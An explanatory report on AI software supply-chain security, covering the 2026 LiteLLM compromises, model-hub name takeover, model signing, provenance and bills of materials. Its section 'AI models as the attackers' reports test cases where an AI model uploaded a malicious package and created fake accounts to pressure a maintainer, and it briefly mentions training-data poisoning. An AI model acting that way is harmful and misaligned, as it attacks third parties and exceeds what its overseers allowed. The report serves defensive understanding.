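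Organisations that look for flaws in their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, which uses a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to correct their own code directly, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The 100-firm example leaves out this weakness of sharing code. The one team that fixes a library for everyone may consist of two people working in their spare time, and making flaws easier to find increases their workload without giving them more time.

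Anthropic's May update doesn't name any AI frameworks, so it provides little evidence of how well this approach works on them. In the clearest example, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz used Anthropic's Claude Code, a publicly available coding assistant, to search the source code of the LiteLLM gateway and found several vulnerabilities. One let an attacker get past the login through the part of LiteLLM that connects AI agents to tools, and the researchers confirmed that it worked on hundreds of servers. Another let someone who was already logged in take full control of the machine. An attacker who combined flaws of this kind could steal the cloud credentials of the company running the gateway.

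Wiz also scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that 9.6% of them either accepted a default administrator key or didn't ask for a key. Attackers could break into those servers without AI. Wiz made the flaws public, but attackers could run the same search with the same assistant and keep the results secret.

Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that attackers have mostly used AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that developers were using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching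 rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined software designed for testing a company's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

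The two statements are consistent if the discovery of so many new flaws has so far helped defenders more than attackers, while attackers have gained most from flaws that people had left unfixed for years. The attacks on Ray followed this pattern a year earlier. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from the comments and structure of the attackers' code that a language model had written much of it, but the weakness it exploited had been public since 2023. However, the NCSC's reports cover organisations in general and don't include a count of the attacks that involved AI software.

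Easier discovery of flaws may also reduce the security advantage of obscure components. Attackers used to concentrate on popular software partly because finding a flaw took weeks of expert work, which was worth doing only if the flaw affected many victims. If a model can search any public library in an afternoon, attackers have much less reason to ignore obscure libraries, which probably have fewer people to fix the flaws. Popular software would still offer more victims per flaw, so it would remain the more attractive target wherever users are slow to update.

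Users now have less time to protect their systems. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC responded to news that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's advice as putting fewer systems on the internet and installing patches within hours. In March 2025, most Keras downloads were still of old versions up to three weeks after the fix. For a weakness like Ray's, which has no patched version to install, only the advice to put fewer systems on the internet helps.

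## What happens when attackers take over a shared package or model hub?

An attacker who takes over a popular package can put malicious code in the next release and wait for people to install it, without having to find a flaw in the package. Installing new releases promptly usually protects people from flaws in older ones, but in this kind of attack it makes them the first victims. The many Keras users who were still downloading old releases would have escaped such an attack.

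Attackers took over LiteLLM, a gateway that stores its users' keys for many AI providers, twice in 2026. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) reports that LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month.

### March: the malware came through a security scanner

The first attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their release pipeline, the steps that turn source code into a published package. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to point to malicious code. A project set to use an older version by its label could therefore get malicious code too.

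LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the malicious Trivy, which was designed to steal credentials. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers say they believe this is how the attackers became able to publish on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and didn't change its source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed the public code would have found nothing wrong.

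Both versions searched the victim's machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM, which gave the attackers more chances to steal secrets. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes a bug in which the malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, and so on until one developer's machine ran out of memory.

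That developer traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings through the research company FutureSearch, which was the first to alert PyPI. PyPI blocked the two versions about 40 minutes after the first upload. The attackers also seem to have tried to slow the public warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that hundreds of bots spammed the GitHub discussion, and that the project owner's account closed it as "not planned".

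The malicious versions reached people who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, since PyPI then supplies the newest. Some of them installed it only as a dependency of another package, such as a framework for AI agents. Users of LiteLLM's official container image weren't affected, because the maintainers build that image from a list that gives an exact version for each dependency and don't use the copy of LiteLLM on PyPI.

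Fixed versions also protected Comet, a company that makes tools for AI developers. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the only secrets exposed were credentials for its automated tests. Comet searched all its engineers' computers and found no version of LiteLLM newer than 1.82.4, and its customer-facing services used fixed versions.

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases for six days while it rebuilt its pipeline, and Google's security firm Mandiant helped investigate. The maintainers compared 20 earlier Python releases and 20 container images with their source code, and all matched. The new pipeline ran its steps in separate environments with access to fewer secrets. LiteLLM also began signing its container images and announced that it was adding provenance, a verifiable record of how a release was built. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive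 and chief technology officer, add that they hired an outside firm to audit the gateway and started paying researchers who report flaws.

### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline published the malware

Two months after the first attack, on 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a settings file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff noticed the mistake quickly, removed the file and listed the keys they needed to revoke, but nobody revoked the master key. The fullest account is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers (Jensen and Wang, 2026).

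The system used a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation to let the AI agents propose changes on GitHub. LiteLLM could have given the agents a separate account that could only propose changes. On 10 October, attackers got into the system with the master key and copied the token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub issues this kind of token after the owner has passed two-factor authentication, so the attackers didn't have to pass it themselves.

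The attackers then added automated tasks to LiteLLM's internal repositories that collected any secrets the build system could read. This gave them the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. They also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI providers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran*, later found that these tasks had run 11 days before the malicious release, so the repositories held evidence of the break-in for that long before anyone acted on it.

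A separate repository controlled how LiteLLM published its releases. The attackers proposed a change that would make it fetch the package from a malicious source, but the repository's strict approval rules blocked it. So they used the owner's token to turn the rules off and made the change.

The attackers still had to start a release and get it approved. Normally an authorised engineer starts it, and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, and let any two engineers start and approve a release between them. The attackers used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attackers remove the rule themselves, and suspect that they used separate accounts to make the logs look normal.

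The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff found out shortly before 13:00, and the Python package was off PyPI by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20, because the staff first had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

This time the official image gave no protection, because the pipeline had also published malicious images. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the labels that pointed to them, including "latest" and "main-stable", so a company that chose the stable image as a precaution could have received the malware too. Users who had pinned an earlier version number were safe, as were paying customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release.

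### Why the new protections did not help

LiteLLM designed most of its March improvements to ensure that a release came from its own pipeline. This would have helped in March, because the attackers had uploaded their files from somewhere else. But in October, LiteLLM later wrote, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid.

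| Control | Why it failed in October |
|---|---|
| Revoking exposed keys | Staff deleted the file but left the master key working for more than four months |
| Two-factor authentication | The stolen token had already passed it |
| Approval of code changes | It blocked the first attempt, but the owner's token could turn it off |
| Approval of releases | One stolen account started the release and another approved it |
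| Signatures | The real pipeline signed the malicious files |

The attackers did the most damage with the owner's token because it could override the controls that were working. If the AI agents had used an account that could only propose changes, a reviewer at LiteLLM would have had to accept the attackers' code. The token was stored in the experimental system, outside the release pipeline, so hardening the pipeline didn't protect it.

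Once LiteLLM suspected that its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. It replaced its signing key on 23 October and later published the new key's fingerprint, a short code that lets users confirm they have the right key.

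On 15 November LiteLLM moved to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity each time it signs a release, so there is no permanent key for attackers to steal and use elsewhere. The change would not have stopped version 1.107.0, because the attackers had the real pipeline sign it.

LiteLLM now also releases fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before publishing them, to keep attackers from learning about a flaw from its patch. It is about to do this for some of the flaws that the security firm Trail of Bits found during a review run with OpenAI.

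The private registry weakens one of the main arguments for shared components, that one patch protects everyone. Companies with access get the fix before attackers can study it, while everyone else runs the flawed version for longer without knowing it is flawed. A private release may still be better than a public one if most users would have been slow to install a public patch. But it depends on the early recipients keeping the fix secret. The registry is also one more distribution point that attackers could take over.

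### How many victims were there?

Reports of both attacks tend to treat downloads, possible exposure and actual theft as if they were the same. The numbers are very different.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | Probably fewer than 88,000 (estimated below) | About 49,000 |
| Organisations possibly exposed | More than 2,500 | No reliable estimate |
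| Evidence that attackers obtained working keys | Some keys still worked in August | Attackers tried out stolen cloud keys the same day |

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the October download count comes from the security company Wiz. Martin also reports that the attack is believed to have hit "tens of thousands of users", but download counts don't measure how many users were affected. An automated build system may download the same package dozens of times a day, and security companies download new releases to inspect them. A company may also download a package once and copy it to hundreds of machines.

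The count suggests that most users were not downloading the newest version. LiteLLM's 95 million downloads a month work out to about 2,200 a minute, or roughly 229,000 while version 1.107.0 was on PyPI. If LiteLLM was as popular in October as in March, only about a fifth of those downloads were of the malicious version. The rest presumably went to users who had pinned an earlier version.

At the same rate, there would have been about 88,000 downloads of all versions during the 40 minutes in March. The best-known estimate of the attack's reach comes from CloudSEK (2026), a company that sells cyber intelligence, which announced in August that the attack might have affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. This estimate is hard to interpret because it includes almost five times as many pipelines as there were likely downloads. Copies passed around inside companies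 could explain part of the gap, or CloudSEK may have counted every pipeline whose secrets the malware could have reached. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) includes CloudSEK's warning that it had reconstructed the exposure and that others needed to verify it, but the headline omits this warning.

The evidence that the attackers obtained real secrets is better. A second company, Hudson Rock, got hold of a large file of stolen material and supported CloudSEK's findings the next day. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys and found they still worked almost five months after the attack, though the organisation they belonged to insisted it had replaced them.

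In October the attackers used what they stole much sooner, trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz recognised this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, but the stolen credentials belonged to someone, so some victims either didn't know or chose not to say.

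Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. LiteLLM has not identified the October attackers.

### The attack on Mistral's library, and why LiteLLM escaped it

LiteLLM avoided a third attack because it did not use the library that the attackers had altered. On 11 May 2026, Aikido Security discovered a campaign, which researchers called Mini Shai-Hulud, in which attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages, and of two packages on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the French AI developer Mistral's official library for sending requests to its models. The malware in version 2.4.6 ran as soon as a program imported the library.

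LiteLLM, which offers access to Mistral's models, explained that its developers had written their own code for sending requests to Mistral. If they had used Mistral's software instead, they might easily have passed the malware on to their own users. They used Mistral's interface without its software, much as vLLM's developers did with OpenAI's. LiteLLM's developers must update their code whenever Mistral changes its interface, but they have one less supplier whose account an attacker can steal.

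In November attackers compromised Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents. Microsoft and Mistral have far more staff than LiteLLM, so small projects with overworked maintainers aren't the only ones at risk. A large company's library may be more attractive to attackers, because developers have more reason to trust it.

### Taking over a name on a model hub

Model hubs have a similar weakness, because most programs identify a model only by its publisher's name and the model's name. In 2025 Unit 42 showed that attackers could exploit names that their owners had given up. If a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name, create a model with the same title and upload different files. Programs that still used the old name would then download the new files. Hugging Face redirected requests for transferred models to their new address, but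 if someone else registered the old name, that person's files took priority.

Unit 42's researchers found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered some of the names, uploaded models containing test code, and ran that code inside both services. Thousands of public software projects also referred to names that an attacker could have claimed. Google responded by checking its catalogue daily for such models.

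An attacker can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a replacement model under it, without stealing a password or defeating any security check. The replacement can be a valid safetensors file. Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision of the model, which Hugging Face identifies with a code calculated from the contents. The new owner can copy the model's name but not this code, so the download would fail. Hugging Face could protect all users by never letting anyone reuse a deleted account's name.

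In 2026 someone also published a malicious model on Hugging Face, disguised as an OpenAI release. Such an imitation reaches only people who choose it by mistake, but an attacker who takes over an abandoned name can reach programs that were set up correctly years earlier. HiddenLayer's attack on the conversion bot could have spread further than either of these.

### AI models as the attackers

During tests in 2026, an AI model carried out two attacks of this kind. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had recklessly discounted signs that its surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide its actions.

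The UK AI Security Institute described the other case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In a July test, the same model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, so the case doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The model attacked just as often when the institute repeated the scenario and told it that its target was a real person. Newer Claude models attacked less.

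Human attackers have used the second method successfully. They used fake accounts to press the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, to accept help from a stranger, who added a backdoor in 2024. The attackers worked under false names for more than two years. If a model can operate all of those accounts cheaply, maintainers of small libraries could face many more such attempts.

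### What spread the harm, and how long detection took

In the LiteLLM and Trivy attacks, automation spread the malware faster than people could react. LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the malicious version of Trivy, and LiteLLM's users' systems then automatically installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. Each pipeline also held credentials that gave access to other systems. Together, the automatic installs and the credentials let TeamPCP get from Trivy, a security scanner, to LiteLLM, an AI gateway, in five days, and from there to users' cloud accounts.

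| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| First known break-in | 19 March, at Trivy | 10 October, at LiteLLM |
| Time until the malicious release | 5 days | 11 days |
| Time until PyPI stopped offering it | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Time until clean-up of the container images | Not affected | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Users who escaped | Those with fixed versions, and users of the official image | Those with fixed earlier versions, and enterprise customers |

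In both cases, the malicious release lasted less than three hours, but the break-in behind it took days to stop. A public release is easier to notice because many people see it at once. Singh (2026) published *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, an analysis of the October malware, on the day the malware appeared. Popular components have an advantage here, because attackers who take over an obscure package would probably have longer before anyone looked.

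The March attack was also caught quickly largely by luck, because a bug in the attackers' code exposed it. An engineer found the XZ Utils backdoor in a similar way, after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. More careful attackers might have kept version 1.82.8 on PyPI for much longer.

Pinning packages to specific versions was the most effective protection, and it takes little effort. A company that waited a day before installing any new release would also have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. However, waiting conflicts with the NCSC's advice to install patches within hours. A company can do both by delaying ordinary releases and making exceptions for urgent security fixes. But attackers who control a package can describe their release as an urgent fix, so someone still has to inspect each exception before it is installed.

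Waiting also works only if somebody else examines the new release in the meantime. Otherwise, users install the same malware later. Security companies that scan new packages automatically can do this checking for everyone.

Recovery takes much longer than removal, because PyPI can withdraw a package for everyone but each victim has to replace their own stolen keys.

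## What does a signature on a model or package prove?

A valid digital signature proves that someone with access to a particular key or account approved an exact set of files. It doesn't prove that the files are safe, or that the right person was using the account. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline put a valid signature on a malicious release. Signatures stop some attacks, but only if users check them and know whose signature to expect.

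### How a publisher signs a model

To sign a model or package, a publisher's software combines it with a private key that only the publisher should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the publisher can share freely.

A model takes more work to sign than a single program because it is a folder of files, some of them enormous. Publishers who follow the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) therefore sign a list of the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that goes roughly like this:

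1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. The publisher uploads the signed manifest as a separate file next to the model, which stays as it was.
5. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. It should load the model only if they match.

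A manifest can cover the settings, tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights, but many publishers sign only some of these. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through an unsigned template and notes that signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent it. Signing and checking everything is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates and settings as files they can edit later. Users can also weaken the check. NVIDIA uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders that add abilities to AI agents, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* mentions an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option on, an attacker could add a file without causing an error.

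Checking the files needn't slow down loading. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing it afterwards added 53% because the machine had to read everything again. The study didn't measure the extra time it takes to check the signature itself, but that time doesn't depend on the model's size.

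### Signing with an account instead of a key

Publishers who use their own key have to keep it secret for years and replace it if someone steals it. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them use an existing account instead. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the steps:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. An automated pipeline can prove its identity in a similar way.
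2. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys in memory.
3. Sigstore's certificate issuer, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account for a short time.
4. The software signs the manifest with the private key, which it never saves to disk.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature, the certificate and the time.

Users can later confirm from the log that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. This is called keyless signing, and LiteLLM adopted it after the October attack. But anyone who gets into the publisher's account can obtain a valid certificate, so the account now needs as much protection as the key did.

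### What a build record adds

A project can also sign a statement about how it built a package, called provenance. It typically names the source repository, the commit and the automated workflow. The usual guidelines for provenance are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which the SLSA project describes as the product of industry consensus. LiteLLM's malicious March releases bypassed its pipeline and had no provenance. But LiteLLM wasn't publishing provenance for any release at the time, so the missing provenance wasn't suspicious.

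Provenance can be genuine and still point to the wrong source code. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found release workflows that edit the code, save the result as a new commit and then publish a package from it. The provenance records the commit that started the workflow, not the one that went into the package.

The researchers tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from their public source code and compared the results with the published files. For packages without provenance, the share of completed rebuilds that matched ranged from 53% on npm to 87% on crates.io, the Rust registry, ignoring differences that don't affect the code. Packages with provenance did better. But when the researchers rebuilt those same packages without using the provenance, the share they could verify fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from how these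 projects build their software. Provenance helps a reviewer find the source code, but someone still has to rebuild the package to confirm that it matches.

### Four attacks

| Attack | Does verification stop it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a file on the hub | Yes, if the signature covers the file and the user's software rejects unsigned models |
| An impostor publishes a lookalike model | Only if the user already knows the real publisher's identity |
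| Someone steals a maintainer's account | Sometimes, if the attacker can't use the project's normal pipeline |
| The publisher's model has learned to misbehave | No |

An attacker who changes a file on a model hub can't produce a valid signature for it, but can delete the old signature. Kliukovkin argues that serving software must therefore refuse to start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes, because displaying a warning gives no protection. The attacker could also replace the model with an older version, or with a different model from the same publisher, and the signature would still be valid. Kliukovkin's design guards against this by checking the model's name and, where possible, its version. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), states that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model,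 which is true of altered files but not of substituted ones.

An impostor can sign a model under their own identity, and the signature will be valid. The malicious model that someone disguised as an OpenAI release could have carried such a signature, and verification would have failed only if the user had checked for OpenAI's identity. Signing helps more when an attacker takes over an abandoned name on a hub, because a program that already expects the original publisher's signature would reject the replacement even if nobody noticed the change.

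An attacker who steals a maintainer's password or upload token often publishes directly, so the release lacks the project's usual evidence of origin, called provenance. The JavaScript package installer pnpm has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker provenance than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17 and missed the other 24, including LiteLLM's March releases, because their packages had never published provenance. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding provenance of their own, for example by building the package in a repository they controlled.

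The rule also blocks ordinary updates. It prevented 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing, 14 of them because a maintainer had published one security fix by hand in 2023. LiteLLM adopted provenance after the March attack but left it out of 56 releases in the 90 days after the attack, and a similar rule would have blocked all 56. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases.

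Attackers who control a project's pipeline can produce all the usual evidence. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own approved pipelines.

A signature does not rule out misbehaviour that a model learned in training. A developer whose training data included 250 poisoned web pages would sign the resulting model in good faith. Google's (2025) guarantee about signed models holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise change the model before publication. If poisoning is discovered later, investigators could use signed records of the training data to find other models trained on the same pages.

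### Whose signature to expect

Users have to know the signer's identity before they can check a signature. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the main OMS tool, explains the tool can't supply the identity because there are "no sensible defaults". IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, tells users of its Granite models to enter a particular IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service.

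This information has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate for checking its agent skills from its "skills" repository on GitHub. If users also get the skills there, an attacker who took over the repository could replace both, and the check would still succeed for new users, though it would fail for anyone who had kept the old certificate.

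Software could instead record who signed the first release it checks and raise an alert if the signer changes. Santos-Grueiro tried this on packages with at least two keyless signatures, and 75.8% of the packages set off an alert. Most of the alerts were false alarms, because the recorded identity includes a branch name or version label from the source repository, and many projects create a new label for each release. Ignoring that part of the identity reduced the figure to 13.9%.

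### Converted copies

A signature on a model's original weights doesn't cover a compressed copy, such as the GGUF versions that volunteers make. A volunteer can sign the copy, but that signature proves only who made it. To confirm that the copy is faithful to the original, a user would have to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough about the software and machine used for someone else to repeat the conversion to GGUF with confidence, and the format has no field for most of this information. The original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the compression) were available for up to 148 of the 198.

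The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They could reproduce one using only the details on the model pages. They reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 processor after copying the compression type of each part of the model from the published file. They also had to change a compiler setting on a different kind of processor, because the setting controls how the machine rounds when it multiplies and adds, and a tiny difference in rounding can change the stored weights.

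A common setting would make most conversions match across the machines that Liu and Tsai tested, and it had no clear effect on quality in the one model they measured. If the people who make GGUF files adopted it and published their settings and calibration data, anyone could check their work. But such a check wouldn't catch the models that Egashira and colleagues trained to misbehave after compression, because that attack uses malicious original weights, which are then converted correctly.

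### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA appears to be the furthest ahead among model publishers in signing models. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. IBM signs its Granite models but describes the feature as experimental. HiddenLayer, which helped write OMS, says Google's Kaggle hub is also adopting it.

Hugging Face matters more because it hosts far more models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that in April 2024 Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing and supported only signatures on individual changes to a repository. It didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on its website to check whether a signature was valid, which offers little protection against someone who has broken into Hugging Face.

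OpenSSF has proposed that hubs sign each model with the uploader's identity, check the signature automatically and display a "signed" label. This would make signing almost effortless for publishers. But an impostor's model would get the same label, so users would still need to check who uploaded the model.

Model signing has spread faster than signature checking. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that companies still had to set up their own checks for models downloaded by their serving software. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks signatures before a model starts on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, but operators have to install it and choose which programs it covers. Kliukovkin's proposal to build checking into KServe, a widely used serving platform, was still under review. No major hub or loading library seems to reject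 unsigned models by default, and nobody seems to have published how many models on Hugging Face have OMS signatures.

Researchers have better figures for packages, though the results depend heavily on which packages they count.

| Packages counted | Share with signed provenance |
|---|---|
| All packages on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% |
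| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% |

The first row comes from Solarin and colleagues and the other two from Santos-Grueiro, who included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. The higher figures probably better reflect the packages a typical developer installs, because registries contain many packages that hardly anyone uses or maintains.

The npm registry signs every release, including malicious ones, with its own key, so its signature proves only that the file came from npm. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires publishers to sign every file. Neither kind of signature shows which source code or build process produced the package, so counting all signatures would overstate how many packages have that proof.

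### One log and one certificate issuer

Keyless signing has made Sigstore a component that many publishers share. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in its first 13 months and that PyPI, npm and Maven have adopted it. Publishers who use its public service all depend on the same certificate issuer and log. Many also share a login provider, since the guide to the OMS tool lists only Google, GitHub and Microsoft for developers who sign models themselves.

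Attackers who took over the issuer could obtain certificates in any publisher's name and use them to sign both packages and models. A break-in at a login provider would expose every publisher that relies on it. Sigstore's main safeguard is a public log of certificates. Its software must reject any certificate that isn't in the log, so attackers can't use a false certificate without leaving a public record.

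That record helps only if somebody checks it. Sigstore leaves it to publishers to watch for certificates issued in their names, and warns that misuse might go undetected if no outsiders monitor the logs. Publishers are best placed to do this because they know when they signed something. But even a publisher that checks constantly will find a false signature only after the attacker has made it. A warning that took an hour would have come too late for many of the people who installed LiteLLM's malicious October release.

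Public logs can also help attackers. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) notes that attackers have used the equivalent logs for website certificates to find new targets. Sigstore's certificates contain the signer's identity, so an attacker could use its log to find accounts worth stealing.

A company can avoid the public service by running its own issuer and log. If its users' software accepts only the private service, someone who breaks into the public one can't use it to sign as that company. But the company has to protect the private service itself, give every outside user the right configuration, and manage with fewer people watching the log. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* proposes creating all the signing keys inside one heavily protected service so that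 fewer machines handle them, but anyone who broke into that service could sign anything.

OMS also allows publishers to use ordinary keys, which don't depend on Sigstore's issuer or log. This may suit a company like NVIDIA, which has the staff to protect a key. A small project is probably more likely to lose its key than to suffer from a break-in at Sigstore, although nobody seems to have measured either risk. A publisher could also sign twice, once through Sigstore and once with its own key. If users checked both signatures, an attacker would have to defeat both, but users would need to know two identities in advance instead of one.

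## Can a standard list of components show who is exposed?

When someone finds malware in a popular package, every company that might use the package has to find out whether it does. A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps because it lists the version of each component in a program and shows which component includes which. A company that keeps an SBOM for each of its systems can search them all at once instead of asking every team to check its own servers. Checking signatures is less useful because a malicious release can have a valid signature, as the LiteLLM release of October 2026 did.

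*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with 17 partner organisations, sets out 17 fields for a list of software components. They include each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and at least one identifier that a computer can look up. The guidance covers AI systems because they are software, but it has no fields specifically for models or training data.

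An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the base model, the data the developer used to fine-tune it, any adapters, and the training code. Serving software such as vLLM is ordinary software, so it belongs in the software bill of materials (SBOM), which an AIBOM should include or accompany.

### Two formats

Most developers who produce these lists use SPDX or CycloneDX. Both formats began with ordinary software and added AI later.

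| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Linux Foundation | OWASP, a software security non-profit |
| Models | A set of fields called the AI profile | A model component with its own model card |
| Datasets | A separate Dataset profile | A data component |
| Outside services | A Service profile, new in version 3.1 | Entries for addresses, logins and data flows |
| Usual purpose | Licences and provenance | Vulnerabilities and automated builds |

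In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they and others wrote the SPDX profiles. A working group open to anyone met 82 times by May 2024, considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. It made compulsory only the few that real projects were most likely to be able to fill in.

The profiles came out in April 2024 as part of SPDX 3.0, which ISO lists as a draft. The edition ISO has approved dates from 2021 and does not include them. CycloneDX already has a formal standard that covers machine learning models, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), which has been in force since December 2025. The Service profile is only in a release candidate, which Bennet (2026) describes in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* as intended for testing.

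The choice of format matters less for finding exposed systems than how the supplier fills it in. For example, SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* is a free-text field where a supplier can describe the training data and methods. A person can read about a dataset there, but a search for the dataset's identifier may miss it. The search will find the dataset if the supplier lists it as a separate component.

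Having two formats is still inconvenient. *AIBoMGen* (2026) warns that partly incompatible standards can confuse developers and stop tools from working together. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, so a company whose suppliers use both formats needs software that can read them.

### What the G7 agencies recommend

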